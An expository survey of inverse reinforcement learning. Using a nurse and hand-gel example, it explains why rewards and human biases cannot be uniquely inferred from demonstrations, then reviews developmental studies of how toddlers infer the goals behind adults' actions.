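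Then the gel runs out, and pressing leaves the hands unclean. Under the hygiene reward, pressing is now worthless and entering costs a point, so the agent stays outside. If there is a sink one step away, it can walk there, wash and enter, which scores $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Under the lever reward, every press still pays 0.9. Pressing for ever is worth

$$0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.9^2 \times 0.9 + \dots = \frac{0.9}{1 - 0.9} = 9,$$

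so the agent never stops pressing. It would ignore the sink even if washing there also paid 0.9, because that plan is worth only 0.81.

The fault comes from attaching the reward to the action instead of the outcome. If the learner keeps the shaped reward in its original form, $R'(s,a,s')$, a press that leaves the hands unclean earns a reward of $0 + 0.9 \times 0 - 0 = 0$, so the agent has no reason to keep pressing. Skalse and Abate show that, in general, shaping on outcomes doesn't change an agent's preferences, however the effects of its actions change, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

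An engineer can define rewards on outcomes, but the recordings don't determine the reward for an outcome that never occurred. If every recorded press worked, the reward for pressing and staying unclean could be any number. Suppose the learner sets it at −10,000. On a ward where the dispenser fails once in a thousand presses, each press made with unclean hands carries an expected penalty of 10 points, so the agent won't press the lever. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the effects of actions, even in one state, some rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well can rank policies in the new environment as differently as any two rewards could.

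A change in the discount factor can also lead to the wrong behaviour. If the hygiene reward is shaped on outcomes, with a potential of 10 for clean hands, the agent loses 9 points by entering clean and 1 point for each step it waits with clean hands. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting forever loses a discounted total of 10 points, so the agent enters, but with a factor of 0.8 it loses only 5, so the agent stays at the door indefinitely. Under the unshaped hygiene reward, it would enter immediately at either factor.

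These are worst cases. Skalse and Abate note that the outlook may be better if true rewards tend to be simple and the learner favours simple rewards. Such a learner would be unlikely to choose a reward of −10,000 for one unseen outcome. It would have less reason to reject the lever reward, because "pressing the lever is good" is about as simple as "entering with clean hands is good".

The choice of state variables also matters. If the state also included the gel level, the recordings would contain no state with an empty dispenser, and so no evidence about the value of pressing in that state. The learner's inductive bias would determine what value it assigned.

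### Watching in more than one environment

The most direct remedy is to watch the nurse in a place where her actions have different effects. Suppose the recordings also cover a ward where the dispenser is broken and she knows it. The state is still only whether her hands are clean, and her reward is the same on both wards.

A rival reward now has to fit her behaviour on both wards. Entering has the same result on each, so the potential for unclean hands must be the same on both. Pressing with unclean hands changes the reward by $0.9\,\Phi(\text{clean}) - \Phi(\text{unclean})$ where the dispenser works, and by $0.9\,\Phi(\text{unclean}) - \Phi(\text{unclean})$ where it is broken. These amounts match only if $\Phi(\text{clean}) = \Phi(\text{unclean})$. The lever reward requires the potentials to differ by 1, so it no longer fits. A nurse with that reward would have kept pressing the broken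 dispenser.

Skalse and Abate credit Cao and colleagues with showing that combining environments reduces the ambiguity in general. But the environments have to differ in a way that distinguishes between the rival rewards, so ten more wards with working dispensers would not reduce the ambiguity here.

More demonstrations of the same kind can still leave part of the reward unknown. For rewards that are weighted sums of given features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ with $n$ demonstrations. In their measure, an error in a combination of weights counts according to how strongly that combination affects the fit to behaviour. If a combination has no effect on behaviour, the measured error can fall to zero while its value remains unknown.

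### Assumptions about what the reward looks like

Economists often remove the ambiguity by choosing one action, called the anchor, and fixing its reward in every state. The policy, the effects of actions and the discount factor then determine every other reward. In a well-known model of how a bus company replaced its engines, the anchor was replacement, and the analyst supplied its cost.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it rules out no pattern of preferences. That is right as long as the environment stays the same. In the ward example, an analyst who sets the reward for waiting to 0 recovers the hygiene reward exactly, because the true reward for waiting was 0. An analyst who instead sets the reward for entering to 0, whether hands are clean or unclean, gets a reward of 1.9 for pressing with unclean hands. This reward fits the nurse's behaviour just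 as well while the dispenser works, but it would make pressing an empty dispenser for ever worth 19. An analyst who wants to predict behaviour under new conditions therefore needs a true anchor, but can't check whether it is true against the recordings.

Another approach is to allow only rewards that depend solely on the state. Adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to separate the reward from the shaping during learning. Kang finds that this works under four conditions: the reward depends only on the state, actions have fully predictable effects, the states connect and the demonstrations cover them in the right way, and training reaches its exact solution. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity returns.

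A reward that depends only on states can't favour the act of pressing itself, so it avoids the problem with the empty dispenser. But it also can't represent the goal of a nurse who performs the gesture as a ward ritual and doesn't care whether her hands are clean, unless the state records that she has made the gesture. An engineer who adopts this restriction assumes in advance that the nurse wants a result, which is a reasonable guess about nurses but not something the robot learned by watching them.

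Engineers can also assume that the reward depends on only a few features. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng treated it as a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed or its distance from other cars, so the learner had to find only the weights. Shehab and colleagues let the learner find the features too. They study goals that change over time, such as those of an animal that explores, gets thirsty and then heads home. They look for a reward that explains the behaviour using as few features as possible.

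They tested whether the result transfers, using a simulated agent that moved around a grid of 25 squares with a home and a water source. The agent's interest in each varied over time. They learned rewards from its behaviour on an open grid, then used those rewards to plan on two altered grids, one with barriers and one with "sticky" squares where the agent usually got stuck. The scores below are the log-probabilities that each policy gave to the moves of an agent pursuing the true reward, so higher (closer to zero) is better.

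| Policy on the new grid | Barriers | Sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| Planned with the true reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Planned with Shehab and colleagues' learned reward | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Copied from the open grid | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |
| Planned with a reward from standard maximum-entropy IRL | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |

The researchers' learned reward closed 94% of the performance gap between copying the actions and using the true reward on the grid with barriers, and 73% on the sticky one. This supports the idea that goals transfer better than actions. But the standard maximum-entropy method did worse than copying on both grids, even though the researchers gave it the true features. That method assumes the reward never changes, which was false here, so learning a goal under wrong assumptions can be worse than copying the actions.

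The transfer test also used the demonstrator's exact policy as input. Estimating a policy from recordings can take millions of recordings. In a related experiment on the same kind of grid, the agent's reward changed abruptly five times during each 50-step run. The researchers' method needed 8 million recorded runs to find all five changes reliably, and it found only about one with 200,000 runs.

### Several demonstrators and sets of rewards

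Instead of choosing one reward, a learner can keep every reward that fits, which researchers call the feasible reward set. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use this idea to combine several imperfect demonstrators who share a goal. Let $d_k$ list how often demonstrator $k$ takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A reward $r$ stays in the set if

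$$\max_{d}\; r \cdot d \;-\; r \cdot d_k \;\le\; \varepsilon_k$$

for every demonstrator, where the maximum runs over all the ways of behaving that the environment allows. In words, demonstrator $k$ must come within $\varepsilon_k$ of the best possible score.

Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of candidate rewards but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set does shrink if the new demonstrator scores only slightly below the best possible and spends enough time on pairs of states and actions that earlier demonstrators never reached. For example, suppose the earlier demonstrators covered ten such pairs and the new one spends a fifth of the time outside them. The set is then guaranteed to shrink if the new demonstrator scores less than 0.02 below the best, on a scale where all the rewards add up to 1. With the right coverage, the set can narrow towards the rewards that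 fit the ideal behaviour, even if no demonstrator comes close to behaving that way.

Someone has to give the method an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short. A hospital might judge that its senior nurses perform closer to the ideal than its trainees, but that judgement doesn't come from footage of either group. The set of possible rewards also always includes the constant reward, under which every demonstrator is perfect, so the researchers still need extra criteria to choose a useful one.

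Keeping the whole set of plausible rewards at least shows where the evidence is insufficient. If going to the sink is best under all of them, the robot can go. If more pressing is best under some, the engineers need to record that situation or ask about it.

### Predicting choices in unseen conditions

To predict what people will do in new conditions, an observer needs to know what they believe as well as what they want. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies this problem for an observer with unusually good evidence, who sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances of each one and the resulting utility. The agent always chooses what its model of the world predicts will be best, and that model is correct about the effects of every decision in the conditions where the observer watched. The observer doesn't see the model and has to predict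 what the agent would do in new conditions.

One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients have one of two levels of blood pressure, and a good outcome counts as 1 and a bad one as 0. The hospital then considers using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to level 1. Two models of the world fit everything the observer has seen but imply opposite treatments.

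| Share of good outcomes | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| In the observed data | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, under one model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, under another model | 80% | 40% |

The disagreement comes from patients nobody has observed in the new condition. In the data, 40% of patients were already at level 1. Treatment B worked for all of them and treatment A for half, which gives B a lead of 0.2 across the whole population. The second drug would move the other 60% to level 1, where their response to either treatment is unknown. They could raise or lower B's lead by up to 0.6. The AI might therefore expect B to do better than A by as much as 0.8 or worse by as much as 0.4, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

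With no other information about the patient, the general test for this kind of change is

$$P_B(\text{good}, z) - P_A(\text{good}, z) > 1 - P_A(z),$$

where $z$ is the condition that the change imposes on everyone, and the subscripts show which treatment patients received. If the inequality holds, the observer can be sure that the agent won't choose A. If 90% of patients had already been at level 1, a lead of just over 0.1 for B would have been enough. Watching the agent in further environments can tighten the limits, as it does for rewards.

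The limits are looser when the observer knows less. Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour rules out nothing if the observer knows only that something about the patients' blood pressure will change, and not how. The same is true if the observer can't see the AI's utility and doesn't know how it relates to what they can see. But if a good visible outcome is also good by the AI's own standard at least 90% of the time, the observer can conclude that the AI expects B to do worse by at most 0.64, compared with 0.4 when the utility is visible.

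A ward robot can see whether a nurse presses the lever on the gel dispenser, and perhaps whether her patients later fall ill, but not how much she values either. Even if it knew her reward exactly, it would also need to know what she believes. A nurse who thinks gel works through gloves and one who knows it doesn't may want the same thing but act differently when wearing gloves.

### Ambiguity that changes what the robot does

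Some of this uncertainty has no effect on behaviour. Skalse and Abate show that if the demonstrator fits the maximum-entropy model and the environment and discount factor stay the same, every reward consistent with the behaviour ranks all possible policies in the same order. Van der Laan and colleagues add that the differences in value between policies are also the same once the analyst has fixed the scale. A hospital could therefore work out how much worse the nurse would rate skipping the gel at night, even without knowing which of the shaped rewards is hers. Calling one of them her real reward may be a matter of convention, like setting sea level at zero metres.

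The choice between the hygiene reward and the lever reward is different, because they agree only while pressing the lever cleans the hands. An engineer can't tell from the mathematics of shaping which ambiguities are safe to ignore. That depends on what might change and which results the nurse would still care about if it did.

Even a perfectly recovered goal may not lead to correct behaviour. If the nurse cares more about finishing her round than about the last few seconds of rubbing, a robot that planned with her reward would cut the rubbing short when it was busy.

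The robot's different body also changes what its actions do. With a single gripper, it can press the lever but can't rub in the gel, so the gripper stays dirty. The hygiene reward would give it a reason to look for another way to clean the gripper, while under the lever reward it would keep pressing, even though the dispenser was full.

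## Can an observer tell a person's goals from that person's mistakes?

Suppose a nurse cleans her hands every time she enters a room, except when a monitor alarm is sounding. She always skips this step during alarms, perhaps because she thinks a patient in trouble needs speed more than clean hands, or perhaps because she wants clean hands as much as ever but forgets when alarms fluster her. Recordings of her would look the same in both cases, but a robot that took on her goals should skip cleaning its gripper during alarms in the first case and clean it in the second.

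Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that people choose the best action, or choose better actions more often. It therefore treats whatever the nurse does every time as what she prefers, so a mistake she makes consistently counts as a goal. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who allows only for random slips can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

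An obvious remedy is to infer the person's mistakes from the data along with their goals.

### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without assuming anything about how rational a person is. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including their skill, biases and forgetfulness. If the planner is $p$, the reward function is $R$ and the resulting policy is $\pi$, then

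$$p(R) = \pi.$$

If an observer already knows the environment and the person's whole policy $\pi$, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, further watching can't teach the observer anything. The observer still has to split $\pi$ into a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$.

Every reward function fits every policy, given some planner. For any policy $\pi$, let $p$ be the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives, so that $p(R) = \pi$ for every $R$. The nurse might want clean hands, dirty hands or as many alarms as possible, and this planner would produce her actual behaviour from each of those goals.

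The table shows five ways to split the nurse's behaviour, and what a robot would do if it competently pursued the reward from each split.

| Planner | Reward | What the robot would do |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses well | Clean hands, but speed during alarms | Skips the gel during alarms |
| Chooses well except under stress | Clean hands at all times | Always cleans its gripper |
| Indifferent: behaves as she does whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Anything at all |
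| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing exactly what she does, 0 otherwise | Copies her |
| Reversed greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing exactly what she does, 0 otherwise | Anything except what she does |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. These pairs fit the nurse's behaviour perfectly but don't explain it, because each one only records that behaviour in the planner or the reward.

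Sensible explanations can also be reversed without changing the behaviour they predict. If a nurse wants clean hands and usually gets them, her behaviour also fits a nurse who wants dirty hands but chooses as if she wanted clean ones. In symbols, if the planner $p$ turns a reward $R$ into behaviour, and $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then $(-p)(-R) = p(R)$. If the nurse does want clean hands, a robot that adopted the reversed reward would work against her.

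This ambiguity is worse than potential shaping, which preserves the ranking of policies as long as the environment stays the same. More varied recordings may not help. Footage from a ward with a broken dispenser could rule out that the nurse wanted to press levers, but only if we assume she was pursuing her goal sensibly. If any planner is allowed, one that stores her behaviour can also store what she does on the second ward, so the new footage would not rule out that goal.

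### How much could a wrong guess cost?

A cautious robot might look for a policy that does tolerably well whatever the nurse wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show that no such policy exists, using a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents with corrupted reward signals. The regret of a policy $\rho$ under a reward $R$ is the best possible score minus the score that $\rho$ gets:

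$$\mathrm{Reg}(\rho, R) = V_R^{*} - V_R^{\rho}.$$

For every policy $\rho$ that the robot could follow,

$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\rho, R) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2} \max_{\rho', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\rho', R).$$

So for any policy, some reward makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible.

If an agent can't tell a person's reward from its reverse, any policy it follows could have at least half the largest possible regret. Suppose that under some reward the best policy scores 10 and the worst scores −10, so the largest possible regret is 20. A policy that scores 4 has a regret of 6. Under the reversed reward, it scores −4 and the best policy scores 10, so its regret is 14. The two regrets add up to 20 for every policy, including doing nothing, so at least one of them is always 10 or more.

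The result describes the worst case, in which the robot can't rule out any reward. It matters less if the robot has good reason to treat the reversed reward as unlikely.

### Why doesn't simplicity help?

Learners often avoid results of this kind by preferring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the hypothesis. They prove that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit the observed behaviour.

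Suppose the shortest program for the nurse's policy is 10,000 bits long, and that it takes 100 bits to write "apply this planner to this reward". Any planner-reward pair that fits her behaviour must then take at least 9,900 bits, because otherwise the pair plus those 100 bits would be a shorter program for the policy. The indifferent pair needs only the policy and a short instruction to ignore the reward. If that instruction also takes 100 bits, the pair takes at most 10,100 bits, so no other pair that fits can be more than 200 bits shorter. The greedy pair is about as short, because it needs only the policy, a rule that gives a point for following it, and a rule for picking the action with the most points.

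Reversing both the goal and the decision method in a sensible explanation of behaviour adds little more than two minus signs. An observer therefore can't use simplicity to tell a nurse who wants clean hands from one who wants dirty hands and keeps failing to get them. This problem goes further than Kripke's complaint that simplicity only helps people choose between hypotheses and doesn't make one of them true.

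Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument or when the questions are reordered. A full account of someone's mistakes therefore contains information about whoever is judging them, which the behaviour doesn't supply. These arguments are informal, but the case against choosing the simplest explanation doesn't depend on them, because even if the sensible pair were as short as any other, its reversal would be about equally short.

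The result depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible explanation and every other pair takes a very long program. The lengths of the shortest programs in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number take little code. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. Still, an engineer who chose a language because it made the right answer short would have supplied that answer themselves.

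Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. The reward of zero is the simplest possible reward, and the greedy planner is about the simplest possible planner, so limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner doesn't help. Counting running time as well as length still leaves the indifferent pair among the best. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a mixture that uses one of them in some situations and another in the rest could still meet the requirement.

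Machine learning engineers rarely compute Kolmogorov complexity. They use regularisation, which penalises a model for complexity, measured in a more practical way. In a note introducing Armstrong's informal version of the argument, Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the 2019 study, points out that the proof doesn't clearly extend to every such technique, but he considers it suggestive evidence that they would fail too.

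### What a normative assumption is

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which concern what someone values or what counts as rational and can't be learned by observing behaviour. One example is the assumption that what a person does in a panic doesn't show what she wants. They compare their result to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further premises.

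These assumptions concern a person's values and rationality, not the rules of her community. A robot could know the hospital's hygiene policy without knowing whether the nurse skips the gel because she disagrees with the policy or because she is flustered. It could also know that she wants clean hands and lapses under stress without knowing whether the policy excuses her during an alarm. The theorem therefore supports the claim that demonstrations don't supply the whole normative context, but only with regard to aims and mistakes. It doesn't show that an observer can't learn which rules a ward enforces.

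### How wrong can the model of the nurse be?

In practice, engineers assume a particular planner, and it is never exactly right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out which errors the usual assumptions can tolerate. They suppose that the demonstrator turns rewards into behaviour in one way and the learner assumes another. Given unlimited data, the learner finds a reward that would produce the observed behaviour if its assumption were true. Skalse and Abate then ask whether this reward has the same best policies as the true one, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

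A learner that assumes a person chooses perfectly is not guaranteed to find the policies that best serve the person's goals if that assumption is wrong in any way. The Boltzmann model works under weaker assumptions. It gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing perfectly afterwards, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the person favours better actions. A learner that uses this model finds the best policies as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best action most often in every state.

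If a nurse forgets the gel in 40% of alarms, a learner that uses a noisy-rationality model can still infer that she prefers to use it, because she does so more often than not. If she forgets it in 60% of alarms, the learner infers that she prefers to skip it. The learner can therefore handle many random slips, but it mistakes an error for a goal once the error becomes more common than the right choice.

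Getting the whole ranking right is harder. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model is guaranteed to do so only if its sole error is the value of $\beta$, and the maximum-entropy model has the same limitation with its own noise setting. An error in $\beta$ only rescales the reward. Suppose a learner that assumes $\beta$ is 1 infers from a nurse's choices that pressing the lever is worth 2 points more than walking in. If it assumed $\beta$ was 2, it would infer a difference of 1 point. Every other difference would halve too, so the order would stay the same.

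*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaced these all-or-nothing standards with a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. At around 0.5, the rewards are more or less unrelated. For the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, the inferred reward is guaranteed to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true one if and only if the demonstrator acts exactly as the model predicts for someone whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's. For example, if stress made a nurse act like a calm nurse who cares slightly less about clean hands, the inferred reward would be only slightly wrong.

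### Small errors with large effects

Skalse and Abate prove that a model can nearly predict the nurse's behaviour without nearly recovering her reward. This holds for any model in which small changes in reward lead to small changes in behaviour, which includes both noisy models.

Suppose one nurse prefers pressing the lever to walking in by 0.02 points, and another prefers walking in by the same amount. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, the first presses about 50.5% of the time and the second about 49.5%. An observer with a slightly wrong model or a modest sample of recordings could mistake one nurse's preference for the other's. A robot that maximised the inferred reward would instead press every time or never. Excluding small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because a reward with large numbers can consist almost entirely of potential shaping and so have almost no effect on choices.

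A wrong discount factor can do as much damage. Suppose the nurse can walk from the door to the bedside directly or by way of the dispenser. Any reward that explains her behaviour with an assumed discount factor of 0.9 will explain it equally well under that assumption if we add 900 points to the step from the door to the dispenser and subtract 1,000 from the step from the dispenser to the bedside, because this change is potential shaping. But if her real discount factor is 0.91, the altered reward makes the route past the dispenser worth 10 points less, because $900 - 0.91 \times 1000 = -10$. Larger additions would distort the comparison further, so the guarantee fails however close the two factors are. A later theorem by Skalse and Abate shows that a nearly correct discount factor need not give a similar ranking of policies, contrary to what they had presumed in their 2023 paper. They prove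 a corresponding result for a learner that is slightly wrong about the effects of actions.

Nobody knows a nurse's discount factor precisely, and she may not have one. Many people prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but 30 days later some of them choose \$100 immediately over \$110 the next day. No single discount factor produces both choices.

All these results concern guarantees, which a single strange reward can break. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of rewards might avoid some of the worst cases, if the true reward remains in the set. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more hopeful result for a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the task but whose behaviour still fits a reward close to the true one. The learned reward then transfers about as well as the demonstrator performs, apart from the usual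 error due to limited data. More demonstrations reduce that error but never remove the error caused by the demonstrator's mistake.

Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, who experimented with many models of human bias from psychology. Wrong models could produce large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

Giving each demonstrator a separate noise level isn't always enough to infer the right rewards. Kim and colleagues construct cases where a maximum-entropy learner that does this still has an error of fixed size, while their own method gets arbitrarily close to the right set of rewards. But their method needs a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal behaviour, and that limit is itself a normative assumption.

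### People agree about each other's mistakes

People judge one another's mistakes all the time, and they often agree. If a nurse walks past the gel during an alarm and then looks at her hands in dismay, most colleagues would say she forgot. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. Because their theorem also applies to human observers, they conclude that people who agree must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they didn't learn from observation. Davidson's principle of charity is one candidate. Behaviour therefore isn't enough by itself, but people's agreement shows that the missing assumptions exist and that a robot could in principle have them.

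People disagree about how many assumptions a robot would need. In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader argued that natural assumptions are plentiful and that a single example refutes the absurd explanations. Someone who makes a sandwich with a kitchen knife could have hurt themselves with it instead, and a reversed reward would imply that they wanted to. Armstrong replied that any particular reward is easy to rule out, but that a vast number of others remain, many of them simpler than the real one. He thought that a few obvious constraints don't leave a safe answer, and that adding enough of them amounts to writing the person's reward by hand. He asked to see the constraints stated explicitly, and suspected that the more explicit they became, the harder they would look to write.

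The commenter is right that hardly anyone would take the degenerate pairs seriously as accounts of a nurse. But the hospital wants to know whether she values speed or makes mistakes under stress, and both explanations describe a sensible person. Assuming that people mostly pursue their goals competently favours the first explanation, even if the second is true.

### Learning how a person plans

Shah and colleagues tested whether a system can learn a person's biases instead of assuming them. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, taking a map and a reward and producing a policy. They could then infer a demonstrator's reward by adjusting the reward given to the network until its policy matched the demonstrator's.

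The method assumes that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. One version also received some tasks with known rewards, so its network could learn from them how the demonstrator planned. The other version had no known rewards, but its network started out imitating a perfect planner and then adapted to the demonstrator.

The demonstrators were programs that moved around 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. Some planned perfectly. Others chose nearby rewards over better distant ones, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the chance that a move would go wrong. Each type also had a noisy variant. To score each method, the researchers planned perfectly using the reward it inferred, then measured how much of the best possible true reward that plan earned.

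| How the learner modelled the demonstrator | Average share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choices | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann choices | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner, with some known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner, starting near rational | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner and reward together, without that start | 2.6% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. Without the near-rational start, however, the inferred rewards were almost useless, as the impossibility result would suggest. That version still predicted behaviour better than the one that started near rational, so an engineer choosing between them by predictive accuracy would have picked the one with the worse rewards. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 63.6% for the near-rational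 version.

Using the network also reduced performance. For a demonstrator who planned perfectly, an exact planning program recovered rewards worth 98.1% of the maximum, while the version with known rewards reached 86.9%. The researchers concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, though better networks might change that. They tested only simulated demonstrators on simple grids and acknowledge that real people may have different biases in different tasks.

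So a system can learn a person's biases from data once it has a starting assumption, such as "she is close to rational" or "on these tasks we know what she wants". Either assumption is normative, and the experiment shows how much the results depend on it.

### Known goals and other evidence

A hospital could use known rewards by running a drill in which it tells the nurse that her only aim is to keep her hands clean, then sounds an alarm. If she walks past the dispenser, stress is a better explanation than a preference for speed. The robot would still have to assume that she adopted the aim she was given and that the drill flusters her as a real emergency would.

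Changes in a person's behaviour over time might also help. The 2026 paper *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* deals with people who are still learning, and notes that earlier work on human biases treated a person's behaviour as fixed. If a new nurse skips the gel during her first few alarms but later uses it, the early omissions look like mistakes. That reading assumes that practice brings people closer to what they already wanted, but her priorities might have changed instead.

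Mistakes can reveal preferences that rational choices would not. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person can move towards either of two rewards but risks falling into a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer cannot tell which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, but the observer can infer her preference from this only if they know she is an optimist.

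A robot could also ask for better evidence. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) requests new demonstrations in which the person attends to features of the task that they had neglected. It then treats their choices about those features as more deliberate than before. This helps it distinguish features the person overlooked from features they don't care about, but it is no longer learning from observation alone.

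The last possibility is to examine the person's reasoning directly. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which beats anything except one unlikely hand, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he is ahead. These opposite goals lead to the same call. An observer that could read her reasoning could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, which would help it tell the goals apart.

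But the observer would first have to work out which part of her brain represented the cards, and even a complete description of a mechanism can fail to show what its goal is. Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses another button. We know the agent's whole program, but the program is consistent with the switch overriding what the agent wants, freeing it to do what it wanted all along, or changing what it wants.

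## How do children work out what a demonstrated action is for?

Young children learn many actions by watching adults, long before anyone can explain to them what the actions are for. They may therefore be a counterexample to the objection that observation is not enough, depending on what they already expect when they start watching. Psychologists have investigated these expectations by showing children failed, awkward or pointless actions and recording what the children do next.

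### Finishing what an adult failed to do

*Understanding the Intentions of Others* (Meltzoff, 1995) tested whether 18-month-olds copy what an adult does or what the adult is trying to do. Meltzoff's laboratory built five objects that no child could have seen before, including a dumbbell that came apart with a hard pull and a cylinder and a string of beads that fitted inside it. Some children watched an experimenter perform the intended act with each object three times. Others watched him try and fail three times, because his hand slipped off the dumbbell or the beads fell outside the cylinder. He gave no sign of failure in his face or words. Each child then had 20 seconds to play with each object.

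The study had 40 children, ten in each of four groups. Those who saw only failed attempts performed an average of 4.0 of the five intended acts, about as many as those who saw the acts succeed (3.8). Children who saw no demonstration performed 1.2, and those who watched the experimenter handle the objects in other ways performed 1.0.

In a second experiment with 60 children, half watched a person fail to pull the dumbbell apart, and half watched mechanical pincers make the same movements. Afterwards, 60% of the first group pulled it apart, compared with 10% of the second. Meltzoff concluded that toddlers see people, but not machines, as having goals. However, neither group saw the pincers succeed, so the children may have recognised what the pincers were doing but been less inclined to copy a machine.

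Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, asked whether children could finish the acts without thinking about intentions. They repeated three of Meltzoff's conditions with 19-month-olds in London and added a fourth, in which a screen hid the experimenter's hands. In this condition, the children saw the beads beside the cylinder and then inside it. The table shows how often children in each study performed the intended act.

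| What the children saw | Meltzoff | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The completed act | 76% | 76% |
| Failed attempts | 80% | 54% |
| The objects before and after, with the act hidden | Not tested | 48% |
| Other handling of the objects | 20% | 25% |
| No demonstration | 24% | Not tested |

Children who never saw anyone act did about as well as those who saw failed attempts. In another experiment, children also performed the intended acts after seeing the relevant parts placed close together. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest that watching failed attempts may teach children what the objects can do. For example, a child who sees beads repeatedly touch the rim of a cylinder might work out where the beads could go without knowing what the adult wants.

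This evidence is weak because each group had only ten children. The 48% was not reliably lower than the 54% or reliably higher than the 25%. The study shows only that a simpler explanation could work. On either explanation, the children were not doing behavioural cloning, because they rarely copied the failure. A robot that cloned these demonstrations would learn to drop the beads outside the cylinder.

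### Turning on a lamp with the head

In 1988 Meltzoff showed 14-month-olds an adult who leaned forward and switched on a lamp with his forehead. A week later, eight of the 12 infants used their own heads, although a hand would have been easier. György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király repeated the demonstration in 2002. For some infants, the adult pretended to be cold and used both hands to hold a blanket around herself, while for others her hands were free. Nine of 13 infants copied the head-touch when her hands were free, but only three of 14 did when her hands were occupied.

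The researchers called this "rational imitation". An adult who uses her head when her hands are free must have a reason, so her method may be worth copying. If she is holding a blanket, she has no choice, and an infant whose hands are free can use them instead. The same reasoning would help a ward robot. If a nurse presses the lever with her elbow while carrying a tray, the elbow probably doesn't matter. If her hands are empty, she may be using her elbow to avoid putting her hands on a lever that everyone touches.

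Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) proposed in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* that the blanket simply distracted the infants. They first reproduced the original result, with ten of 14 infants copying the head-touch when the adult's hands were free and four of 14 when they were occupied. In a new condition, the adult put on the blanket five minutes earlier, during a warm-up game, and played without using her hands. This should have made it even clearer that she couldn't use them, but 11 of 15 infants copied her. When the researchers instead placed bright smiley faces beside an adult with free hands, eight of 15 copied, which did not differ reliably from either original condition.

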